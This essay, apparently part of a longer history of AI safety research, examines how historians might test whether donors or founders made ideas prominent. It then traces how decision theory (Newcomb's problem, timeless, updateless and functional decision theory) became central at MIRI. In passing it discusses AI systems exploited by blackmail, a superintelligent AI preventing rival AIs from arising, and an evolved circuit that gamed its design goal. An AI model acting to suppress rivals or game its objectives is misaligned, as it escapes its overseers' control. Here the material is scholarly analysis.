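Historians usually start with dated documents, which are good for ruling out explanations. Bostrom described the paperclip maximiser in 2003, so no grant from Open Philanthropy can explain where it came from. Documents are less reliable as evidence of why people made a choice, because most public ones were written with an audience in mind. MIRI's 2013 strategy, for instance, was also an appeal for money. Private records would be better evidence, but in AI safety these are mostly emails, chat messages and donors' internal notes, which few outsiders have seen. Recollections fill some of the gaps, but how things turned out affects what people remember, and researchers whose ideas failed have less reason to write memoirs.

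Interviewers can ask about reasons that nobody wrote down. The graduate student who told Taillandier and colleagues that population ethics had changed his mind would appear in a count of papers as one more safety researcher. But even honest people may not know what they would have worked on if a fellowship had turned them down, and people who depend on a donor may not want to discuss the donor's influence. People who left a field are also much harder to reach than those who stayed. An observer at meetings can see people drop an idea before anyone writes it down, but few meetings admit observers.

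Citation counts give a rough idea of how much research attention an idea receives. A citation may be an endorsement, an objection or a courtesy, and citation indexes cover forum posts badly. A co-authorship network, which links researchers who have written a paper together, can show that two groups rarely collaborate. Roytburg and Miller have drawn one for AI safety and AI ethics. But the network could look the same whether one group had shut the other out, the two liked different problems, or they had never met.

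Text clustering lets researchers sort thousands of documents without choosing the categories beforehand. Typically, a program turns each document into a long list of numbers, so that documents with similar wording get similar numbers, and then groups the ones that lie close together. Kirchner and colleagues (2022), in *Researching Alignment Research*, analysed papers and forum posts on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. They found that the field was growing quickly, and they divided it into five clusters:

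- Agent alignment deals with systems that act in a real or simulated environment.
- Alignment foundations is theoretical work and includes agent foundations.
- Tool alignment covers systems that are not agents, such as language models, and includes interpretability.
- AI governance deals with laws, policies and institutions.
- Value alignment tries to work out what people prefer and to stop AI systems from acting against it.

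Kirchner and colleagues chose the labels for the clusters the program produced. Two years later, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reported that they "discover five clusters", which implies that the field itself has five parts. The same passage lists one paper on adversarial training (training a system on inputs designed to make it fail) under both agent alignment and tool alignment. So the borders between clusters are not very sharp, and other reasonable settings might have produced four clusters or eight.

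These clusters are also too broad to answer most questions about single ideas. The foundations cluster combines decision theory with research on what training rewards a system for doing and on which concepts different minds would share. Research on decision theory could have fallen sharply while the cluster grew. The data end in 2022, before most of the field's current members joined.

Such counts can also mislead because of how the papers were collected. Kirchner and colleagues' data showed a recent fall in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before journals publish it. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, their summary for forum readers, says that the fall surprised them and turned out to be an error caused by their collection method. They corrected it in the dataset they released. A historian who trusted the first graph might have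 concluded that safety researchers were abandoning academic publishing.

Grant records are essential for testing the donor explanation because they give dates, amounts and recipients. But donors often fund an organisation that pursues several ideas at once, and they may announce a grant long after deciding on it. The worst gap is that donors rarely publish rejected applications, so researchers usually can't compare the ideas a donor chose with similar ideas it nearly chose.

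### What happens when a star scientist dies

A natural experiment is an outside event that changes one possible cause, so researchers can see its effect. It works only if the event had nothing to do with the merits of the ideas involved. In AI safety, the obvious candidate is the collapse of FTX in 2022. The mid-career deaths of leading scientists in biology provide a cleaner natural experiment.

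Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, half of them at 61 or younger. For each paper these scientists led in their last five years, an algorithm found other articles on the same subject by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. Each set of articles counted as a subfield. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, for example, led 12 papers in his last five years and so accounts for 12 subfields, including one on how yeast forms spores. The algorithm ignored citations and co-authorship because Azoulay and colleagues wanted to measure how these changed.

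This produced 3,076 subfields in which a star scientist had died. Azoulay and colleagues matched them with 31,142 others, built in the same way from papers in the same journals and years by eminent scientists of similar age who were still alive. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in each subfield that lost a star with the change in its matches over the same period.

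The matched subfields were needed because activity in both groups typically peaked about two years before the death (or before the matching date, for scientists who lived) and then declined. The subfields that lost a star shrank more slowly than the others, but someone who looked only at them would have blamed their decline on the death.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, total output rose by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The increase among non-collaborators was greatest for papers that were later highly cited. They published about 38% more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1%, but no more than before in the least-cited quarter.

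Most of the new authors had done little work in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on its mainstream questions using newer ideas from elsewhere, and mostly did not overturn what was already known. The pattern also held after sudden deaths, when the star had no time to arrange a succession.

It is harder to say why these people had stayed away. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a government funding panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal, so few of them could have blocked rivals directly. The increase was about 18% where the star had received more research money than the median and about 1% elsewhere, which suggests that an imposing figure deters newcomers just by being there. Entry was also lower where the star's collaborators held influential positions. But while the deaths were due to chance, the stars' eminence and connections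 were not, and their subfields may have differed in other ways. Azoulay and colleagues therefore treat these comparisons as correlations.

The main result is that some very successful papers appeared only after the star had gone, which counts against the view that good ideas win regardless of who is in charge. This supports a mild version of the founders' explanation, in which prominent people hold back other approaches without trying to. It does not show that science as a whole lost much, because the newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere.

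### Judges who took an economics course

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) more directly addresses what donors can do. It studies a two-week course for American federal judges on law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran the course from 1976, with money from business foundations and corporations. He once asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing what the course might do for competition law, and all of them paid within weeks. The lecturers included the economists Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

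Judges who liked economics may have been keener to attend the course, which would bias a comparison with judges who never went. Ash and colleagues therefore compared attending judges with colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The organisers accepted judges in order of application and, until the late 1980s, had more applicants than places, so the year a judge got a place was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges could not start choosing different cases after the course.

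Ash and colleagues measured how closely the wording of published opinions resembled the vocabulary of law and economics, and examined votes in about 200,000 appeal cases and roughly a million criminal sentences. After the course, judges used more economic language, by about half a standard deviation in the early years. They became 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against agencies that regulate labour and the environment, and 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase in prison sentences was 8 points for crimes that did not involve drugs and 4 points for drug crimes, though the latter was statistically hard to distinguish from zero. Friedman argued in his lectures for legalising drugs, so this difference is roughly what one would expect if the judges had absorbed particular arguments and not just a generally more conservative outlook.

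Ash and colleagues compared the course with other attempts at persuasion, using their lowest estimate for economics cases, a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of conservative votes. Before the course, 46% of votes in these cases were already conservative, so the course changed about 9% of the remaining votes. A similar calculation for the effect of Fox News on Republican voting gives 11.6%.

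This evidence is good, but not as strong as the evidence from the deaths of scientists. Judges' votes on regulation had begun to shift in the three years before they took the course, and Ash and colleagues cannot fully rule out that some enrolled because their views were already changing. The method also detects only short-term effects, because the comparison judges soon took the course too. When Ash and colleagues added judges who never took it, the effect on language disappeared, apparently because those judges were learning economics from other sources.

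Some of the claims have also changed between drafts. In 2019, Ash and colleagues reported that judges who merely sat on cases with former students also picked up economic language, but they found little sign of this in the later version. An earlier abstract also reported laxer rulings on competition law, based on about 100 cases, but the abstract published in 2026 omits that result.

A similar study of AI safety courses would need records of who applied and when. If organisers choose the most committed applicants, a later difference between accepted and rejected applicants is weak evidence that the course caused it. It would be much fairer to compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, or to compare people on a waiting list that moved by chance.

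### Histories of fields that donors tried to build

Many important events happen only once, so researchers have to rely on case histories. When Open Philanthropy was deciding how to support AI safety, Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed the history of several fields for the foundation in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. The review concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for fellowships, conferences and professorships, often work. Muehlhauser chose cases mainly because they resembled AI safety as it looked in mid-2016 and had useful sources. Fields that fail early seldom attract historians, so this sample probably makes field-building look easier than it is.

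Two of the fields Muehlhauser included hardly grew. One was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, and the other was molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought publicity before they had done much technical work and were rude about scientists in neighbouring fields, who then kept them out. Donors still supported both fields for decades. Muehlhauser acknowledges that the ideas may have been infeasible, in which case these examples fit the merit explanation better than the donor one.

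The case Muehlhauser examined most thoroughly is bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Donors and other early funders spent $10–20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, started in 1971 with money from the Kennedy Foundation, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% did by 1984. Many used a textbook by early members of the Kennedy Institute because there was little else to assign. Muehlhauser suspects that the field would have grown much more slowly without donors.

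One better test is to compare communities that faced the same question separately. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who compares American medicine with European. Heart transplants and kidney machines raised the same moral problems on both continents. In Europe, medical societies continued to decide how to handle them. Dutch doctors negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and Britain's health service quietly rationed dialysis by age. The American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903, so American officials turned to philosophers and theologians. Europe had the same technology, so new technology alone cannot explain why bioethicists gained so much authority in the United States.

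Baker's explanation is that American doctors left a vacuum. This is plausible, but the United States also had richer private foundations, and comparing two places cannot separate the two causes. In AI safety, a researcher might compare LessWrong with the philosophers and economists who had studied rational choice for decades. Those groups were only partly separate, though, because people on LessWrong had read the philosophers.

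The best-known story of a foundation shaping a science is about the Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who joined the foundation in 1932, believed that the tools of physics and chemistry could answer questions about living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's papers, Weaver's staff looked for scientists whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to turn to biology. The programme, which ran from 1933 to 1951, paid for Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes control metabolism. By the 1950s, government and industry were spending on a larger scale, and Weaver planned the foundation's exit.

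Philanthropy Roundtable, an American association of donors, credits the Rockefeller Foundation with establishing molecular biology "almost singlehandedly". *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* notes that many historians make a weaker claim, that Weaver and the foundation were vital in creating the conditions for the field. The historian Pnina Abir-Am disputes even this. She argues that the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods in the life sciences but had no direct part in the rise of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. García Deister (2011) summarises and extends her argument in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. A donor can spread methods without helping to create a discipline, and part of the disagreement is about which of the two should be called "molecular biology".

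Searching old papers for the name "molecular biology" can give misleading results. Weaver first called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and coined "molecular biology" only in 1938. A search for that term would miss the programme's first five years. It would also place Weaver, a donor's employee, at the start of the field, regardless of who had done the science.

The best evidence that Rockefeller made a difference is that Weaver's staff had to persuade people, which a donor who only backs likely winners does not need to do. This evidence comes from the foundation's side, however, so a historian would want to check it against the scientists' earlier plans. The foundation was also unusually powerful. Kohler points out in *The Management of Science* that large private foundations were the main patrons of American academic science before the Second World War and a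 source of its ideas and policies.

### One idea and one grant

Suppose a donor gives $5 million for research on an idea in AI safety. Researchers published 10 papers on it in the year before the grant and publish 40 in the third year after the grant. Did the grant make the idea prominent?

An investigator would first put the events in order: when people began writing about the idea, when they got their first good result, when the donor became interested, when it decided to fund the work, when the money arrived and when the recipients hired anyone. If the number of papers had already doubled in the two years before the decision, some of the later growth would probably have happened without the money. Papers that appear a month after the money arrives must describe work that began earlier, perhaps in the hope of a grant.

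The test also needs comparison ideas, preferably ones that the same donor seriously considered and rejected at the time. Suppose there are four, each with about 10 papers a year and similar growth beforehand. If they average 25 papers by the third year, then the field's general growth accounts for 15 of the funded idea's 30 additional papers, and the grant might explain the other 15.

Suppose a funder backs one idea and rejects four others, which go on to reach 12, 18, 25 and 45 papers. If the idea with 45 papers has overtaken the funded one, the apparent effect of funding could easily be luck. Even if the funded idea had come first, it would have a one in five chance of doing so by luck alone. Reducing that chance to one in twenty, the usual standard in social science, would require 19 comparison ideas.

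The investigator should then check who wrote the 40 papers. If the recipients wrote nearly all of them, the donor has bought research but has not yet made the idea central, because that would require other people to start teaching it, citing it or working on it without being paid to. If the recipients previously worked on one of the comparison ideas, the grant has lowered that idea's count while raising the funded idea's count, so the difference between the two will exaggerate how much new work the money produced.

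Most of these tests require rejected applications, reviewers' scores and notes explaining funding decisions, which only donors hold. Grants that arose from a chance meeting, such as a programme officer sitting next to someone at dinner, are much more useful than grants that followed an impressive result. The meeting was unrelated to the quality of the idea, whereas an impressive result would have attracted researchers even without the grant. Investigators should collect papers and forum posts for every idea using one search rule, fixed in advance, so that collection errors affect all the counts alike.

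A simple check is to repeat the calculation as if the donor had made the grant two years earlier. If the funded idea was already pulling ahead of the others by then, at least part of the difference comes from the donor's choice of idea rather than its money.

### What carries over to a small field

Most of these methods need more cases than AI safety has. Azoulay and colleagues studied thousands of subfields, averaging about 76 articles each, in a profession that employed more than 200,000 people in American medical schools alone. A field of a few thousand people might contain a few dozen distinct ideas. If one of them produces 40 papers a year, an 8.6% increase would add three or four papers, but the count typically varies by about six by chance, so only a large effect, such as a doubling, would be detectable.

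The finding that stars deter newcomers probably does apply to AI safety, where one person can have more influence than in biology, but the reason may be different. Few of the star biologists who died had direct control over grants, whereas AI safety's largest donor relied on leading researchers for its understanding of the field. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. They expect new approaches to meet less resistance where people work alone or in very small groups, which roughly describes agent foundations. They expect insiders to keep control where research needs expensive equipment, which roughly describes experiments on the largest AI models.

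The study of judges makes it plausible that a donor-funded course can change how people reason, at least for a few years. But federal judges are appointed for life and gained little by adopting Manne's ideas. Students who take an AI safety course may want work in the field, so a change in what they write could come from wanting a job as much as from being persuaded.

Muehlhauser's cases support the claim that donors can enlarge a young field, which is different from deciding which ideas succeed within it. He thinks neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, may have succeeded mainly because its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who had the means to spread them. This suggests that donors deserve less credit when an idea also serves powerful commercial interests. In AI safety, learning from human feedback has commercial backers of this kind and agent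 foundations does not, so growth in agent foundations would be much stronger evidence of philanthropy's power than the growth of learning from human feedback is.

The Rockefeller case fits AI safety's early years better than it fits the field today. Weaver's foundation could redirect scientists partly because few others were paying for academic research. Open Philanthropy was in a similar position in 2016, but AI companies now pay for much of the work.

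## Why decision theory became a central problem

Decision theory is a good test case for these methods because dated emails and forum posts document almost every step of its rise, and it had no commercial backers. Rival theories of rational choice agree about most everyday decisions, but MIRI's researchers cared about a small family of puzzles where the theories disagree, usually because someone has predicted what the chooser will do.

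### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the most famous of these puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the chooser to take only that box. Nothing can now change what is in it.

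In evidential decision theory, the best action is the one the chooser would be happiest to learn they had taken. People who take only the opaque box find the million 99% of the time, so they can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both are sure of $1,000 but find the million only when the predictor was wrong, so they can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Taking one box is therefore the better choice under this theory.

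In causal decision theory, only the effects of an action count. Let *p* be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Since the choice cannot change *p*, taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

The same dispute arises even if the predictor guesses people's choices only very slightly better than a coin would. If she is right with probability *q*, the evidential calculation favours one box whenever *q* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, which holds for any *q* above 50.05%.

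One-boxers end up rich, which looks like a good argument for evidential theory. Causal theorists reply that the predictor is just rewarding irrational people, and they have a puzzle of their own. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the chooser and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, then 89.2% of smokers and 10.8% of non-smokers get cancer. Under evidential theory, the expected value of smoking is $109,000 and that of abstaining is $892,000. An evidential theorist would therefore give up a harmless pleasure because abstaining is evidence of not having the lesion, even though it has no effect on whether they have it.

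Some evidential theorists answer that anyone who notices a craving already has the bad news, so smoking gives them no further evidence. But they think the same reasoning supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which a person should take one box and also smoke.

### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Nozick had challenged one-boxers to explain how the two puzzles differ. Yudkowsky (2010) took up the challenge in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replacing cigarettes with chewing gum because readers know that real smoking is dangerous. In this version, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to deadly throat abscesses. But chewing gum lowers the death rate, from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else.

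If a causal theorist could bind herself in advance, she would commit to taking one box, because that would cause the predictor to put the million in. She would see no point in committing to avoid gum, because that could not change her genes. So the puzzles differ even by her own standards, because the predictor acts on a model of how she reasons, whereas the gene has nothing to do with her reasoning about gum.

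In timeless decision theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation. It assumes that anything else that runs the same computation, or models it accurately, will produce the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the other will too, although neither affects the other. An agent that reasons this way therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

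Wei Dai's updateless decision theory goes a step further, as illustrated by counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks you for $100. On heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. A timeless reasoner takes this into account, sees that paying would only lose her $100, and refuses. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. An updateless reasoner follows the policy that looked best before she learned anything, so she pays.

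Dai's first version chose the best response to each observation separately. In February 2010 he corrected it, using an example in which two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, each win $10 if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one. Neither copy can find a winning response by considering only its own label. The corrected version compares whole policies, which assign an option to each label. Two of the four possible policies win, and any fixed tie-breaking rule leads both copies to choose the same policy.

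Under functional decision theory, the 2017 successor to timeless theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Timeless Decision Theory* now describes the older theory as replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares stress a case in which both standard theories do badly, Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller dying in the desert meets a driver who will take her to town only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can predict with 99% accuracy whether she will pay, and death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Under either standard theory, she has no reason to pay once she is in town. The driver foresees this and usually leaves her behind, so her expected loss is $990,000. A traveller who reliably pays has an expected loss of only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

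### From a magazine column to a research agenda

Martin Gardner introduced Newcomb's problem to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1973, and Nozick discussed readers' letters there the next year. Douglas Hofstadter, who succeeded Gardner at the magazine, argued that perfectly logical strangers should cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, since each knows that the others will reason the same way. He called this superrationality and included the argument in a 1985 book. Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as, among other things, a formal version of Hofstadter's idea.

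Dai started from a different problem. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he began posting in 1997 to Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list, and in January 1998 he launched everything-list, for people who took seriously the idea that all possible universes exist. If copies of a person exist in many universes, it is hard to assign a probability to her being any particular copy. Dai tried to avoid this difficulty by asking what she should do. He posted on probability and decision theory in 1998 and on "multiverse decision theory" in 2002. He later called an email of 29 March 2006 an early form of updateless decision theory. Five weeks after that email, MIT Press published *Good and Real* by Gary Drescher, who had independently been looking for a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

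Dai sent nearly all of this to everything-list. On SL4, Yudkowsky's own mailing list for discussing superhuman AI, Dai's posts had titles like "supergoal stability" and "SIAI's direction". That fits his recollection that he was interested in both subjects but did not connect them until Yudkowsky hinted at an unpublished theory, though a 2008 SL4 post called "prove your source code" suggests he was getting close to connecting them.

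According to Dai, Yudkowsky had withheld the theory to test who was good enough at philosophy to work on Friendly AI. He had asked the institute's own staff to reconstruct it, and none of them came very close. On 13 August 2009, six months after LessWrong opened, Dai published an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, saying that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish soon. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI that has access to its own source code and has to choose an output. Yudkowsky published *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* within a week. By 20 August, Drescher was proposing another theory in the comments.

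Yudkowsky's paper came out in 2010, and a private mailing list for decision theory was running by April of that year. By 2012 the institute was supporting research associates who worked mainly on the subject. People on LessWrong disagreed about whether to seek academic publication. One worry was that professors would either ignore updateless theory or adopt it without the part about AI. The dates here come from *Timeline of decision theory*, which Issa Rice began. It is written from LessWrong's side, as its label for the period up to 2006, "the bad old days", shows.

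*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), one of the papers behind MIRI's technical agenda, gives the clearest argument for including decision theory in AI safety. The argument starts from the limits of testing. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a very capable AI will meet situations its designers neither tested nor imagined, and that to trust it there, designers need to know why its way of deciding is a good one. That requires a definition of the best decision, even if no computer could calculate it in practice.

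They then argue that neither standard theory supplies such a definition, because blackmailers could exploit an AI that followed either. For example, a trading AI might think there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI perfectly, writes a letter demanding $100 million. She sends it only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An AI that follows evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. An AI that always refuses has an expected loss of only $0.6 million.

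A causal reasoner would ignore that letter but give in to a simpler threat. Suppose a researcher plants a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI pays her $100 million within a day. Once the virus is in place, paying costs less than refusing, so a causal reasoner pays. The researcher would never have planted the virus if she had expected the AI to refuse.

### Conflicting reasons for the work

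MIRI studied decision theory mainly to understand how AI systems pursue goals, according to Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications for many years. In his view, the standard theories give such strange advice that people must be misunderstanding something basic about decisions, and resolving that confusion would help them understand AI systems. MIRI's Nate Soares compared this work to developing a theory of gravity, which helps engineers plan a rocket far better even though it isn't a rocket design. The blackmail cases suggest that MIRI feared someone would build an AI with the wrong decision theory, but Bensinger has said that this was never the main reason.

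*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example of the kind of gap Bensinger meant. A program designed to get as much money as possible can take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each action would pay, takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program proved the claim "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. It would then not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then the statement is provable. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

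A program that has too much information about itself cannot coherently reason about what would happen if it acted differently. By 2019, MIRI treated decision theory as one of four parts of the wider problem of how to describe an agent that exists within the world it reasons about.

In 2026, Dai remembered the early motive differently. As he described it, people had to solve decision theory completely before anyone built a superhuman AI, because a mistake might be catastrophic. The AI might give in to threats from agents that had only predicted its behaviour, commit too slowly in a contest where whoever commits first wins, or be unable to cooperate with other AIs.

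This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's account, and Yudkowsky gave reasons of both kinds in 2018. One was that a causal reasoner could be exploited. In a game where two players divide $10, the first proposes a split, and if the second rejects it, neither gets anything. If the second player is an AI with a better theory, it could predictably reject anything under $9.99. A causal reasoner would then offer $9.99, because keeping a cent is better than getting nothing. Yudkowsky's other reason was that programmers should understand a theory one step more sophisticated than the one they build, so that they know what they are giving up. Partial progress would be worth something if the aim is to understand reasoning, but it might not prevent exploitation, because a nearly correct theory might still be exploitable.

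In 2026, Eli Tyre questioned Dai's version by reconstructing what the early institute expected to build, which was a "seed AI" that would improve itself until it was superintelligent. Most of its parts would be flawed at first, and the AI would find and replace them. Tyre asked why it would not repair its decision theory in the same way, since it could notice as easily as the institute's researchers had that it was exploitable.

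Yudkowsky answers that a causal reasoner would make the wrong change to itself. If it rewrites itself on Tuesday, it will take only one box when a predictor examines it after that, because the rewrite affects the prediction. If a predictor examined it on Monday, the rewrite can't affect her prediction, so it will go on taking both boxes forever and see nothing wrong with that. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper argued that a self-modifying agent would choose to imitate a timeless one on "a large class of problems", which leaves room for such exceptions. In this respect a decision theory is like a set of goals, which an AI need not correct merely because it becomes more intelligent.

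The answer seems right, but it doesn't show that the exceptions matter. Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on nearly everything else, thought it more than 99% likely that a superintelligent causal reasoner with the right goals would be good enough. The first such AI could prevent the rise of any rival that might exploit it. Yudkowsky conceded that a first AI with a limited task could probably use causal decision theory safely if it could not freely rewrite itself.

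The early institute also had more ambitious plans. Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* cites a passage from about twelve years earlier, according to which Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself, or something like it, creating Friendly AI. Dai had been objecting to this plan since 2004. Edge's biographical note *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* includes among his concerns a decision theory for AIs that keep their preferences while rewriting their own code. In 2012 Yudkowsky said he distrusted any proposal to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its designers could not. Dai thought the AI would ideally work out decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, but he worried that it might do the philosophy badly.

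A team that expected to write an AI's decision rule by hand needed a solution to decision theory to complete its design. A company that trains a neural network on text doesn't write that rule by hand, so it has no line of code in which to put a solution. This probably explains much of the difference in priorities between the early institute and today's AI companies.

### How philosophers received the theories

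In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published the report he had written on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as a referee for a philosophy journal. He had recommended another round of major revisions, but the paper had already been through one and the editors rejected it. Schwarz, who works on decision theory, separated his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from his reasons for thinking the paper was not ready to publish.

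Schwarz thinks functional decision theory is wrong because it gives what he calls insane advice. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under the theory, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend not to target people who refuse. But you are already being blackmailed, and Schwarz doesn't see how your chances of avoiding this situation could matter now. He admits that neither side can prove its point from neutral premises.

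Schwarz also questions the claim that functional reasoners do better. They face blackmail less often, but once they face it they do worse than people who pay. In another case, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he must have children and be miserable. To get an agent that cooperates and resists threats, Schwarz would rather build a causal reasoner that cares about others and has a vengeful streak.

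Schwarz's complaints about the paper itself were more technical. To apply functional decision theory, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output that it does not give. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the theory gives no usable advice if such suppositions are understood in the ordinary way, and Yudkowsky and Soares offered no other way to understand them. MIRI's researchers also listed this as an unsolved problem. Schwarz also complained that the paper did not mention similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, though the version that Yudkowsky and Soares put online credits a 1994 paper by Gauthier.

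Schwarz denied that the journal had rejected the paper because its authors were outsiders. Leading philosophy journals reject over 95% of submissions, and he thought this one could have succeeded after further revision. His view gained some support in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most prestigious in the discipline, published a defence of functional theory that Soares had written with the philosopher Ben Levinstein. In their main case, a man learns that Death has predicted which city he will be in tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. He can stay in Damascus or pay to flee to Aleppo. A causal reasoner who decides to stay has reason to think that Death is in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer, but once he decides to flee, Damascus looks safer. A functional reasoner sees that he will meet Death either way, so he stays in Damascus and saves the money.

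In 2019, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, published a critique of functional decision theory on LessWrong. In his best-known case, you must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she expected you to take the right-hand one. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You can see a bomb in the left-hand box. Under functional decision theory, you should still take that box, because people with that policy almost never find a bomb and always save $100. The policy has the higher expected value for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars, but MacAskill finds it absurd to choose to burn to death when you can see that the prediction was wrong.

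MacAskill also pointed out that a predictor might not model anyone's reasoning. If she had noticed that Scots tend to take one box while English people tend to take both, she could predict choices fairly well by asking where people come from. Functional decision theory would then advise taking both boxes, although the chooser's situation looks almost the same as before.

Supporters mostly defend the odd conclusions. In a reply to Schwarz that LessWrong readers admired, one writer argued that someone who receives a blackmail letter can't rule out being the imaginary victim in the blackmailer's prediction. By refusing, that imaginary victim prevents the real letter. Schwarz answered that he is quite sure he is real. The exchange didn't settle the disagreement, but LessWrong's writers have also found problems with the theory themselves. Suppose 99 timeless reasoners and one causal reasoner meet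 in random pairs for a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows which one is the causal reasoner. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual betrayal gives each 1, and someone who betrays a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the timeless reasoners cooperate because their partner is almost certainly one of them, they average 2 × 98/99 = 1.98 points and the causal reasoner gets 3. The theory's supporters still have no agreed answer. Dai now thinks the main use of decision theory for AI safety is to show how hard such problems are, which he takes as a reason to pause AI development.

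### Dai's argument that it was a fluke

In 2026, Dai called decision theory's central place in AI safety a fluke, referring particularly to updateless theory. He said that in most possible histories, nobody like Yudkowsky exists, or that person cares about something else. His evidence was that interest is low where Yudkowsky has had little influence. Anthropic and OpenAI rarely mention decision theory in connection with safety, and academic philosophers study decision theory but mostly ignore updateless theory. Dai has no obvious personal motive for saying this, since he owes much of his reputation to decision theory's prominence in AI safety.

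The theories would probably have appeared without Yudkowsky. Gauthier argued in the 1980s that rational people would become disposed to keep agreements and would then keep them even when cheating would benefit them. Hofstadter had described superrationality by 1985. In 1991 the philosopher John Leslie pointed out that if you kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your perfect clone kills one too, and he applied the idea to Newcomb's problem. Drescher and Dai were both working on such theories by 2006. In May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a procedure devised by Joshua Von Korff under which an agent takes one box and also smokes, the combination Yudkowsky wanted.

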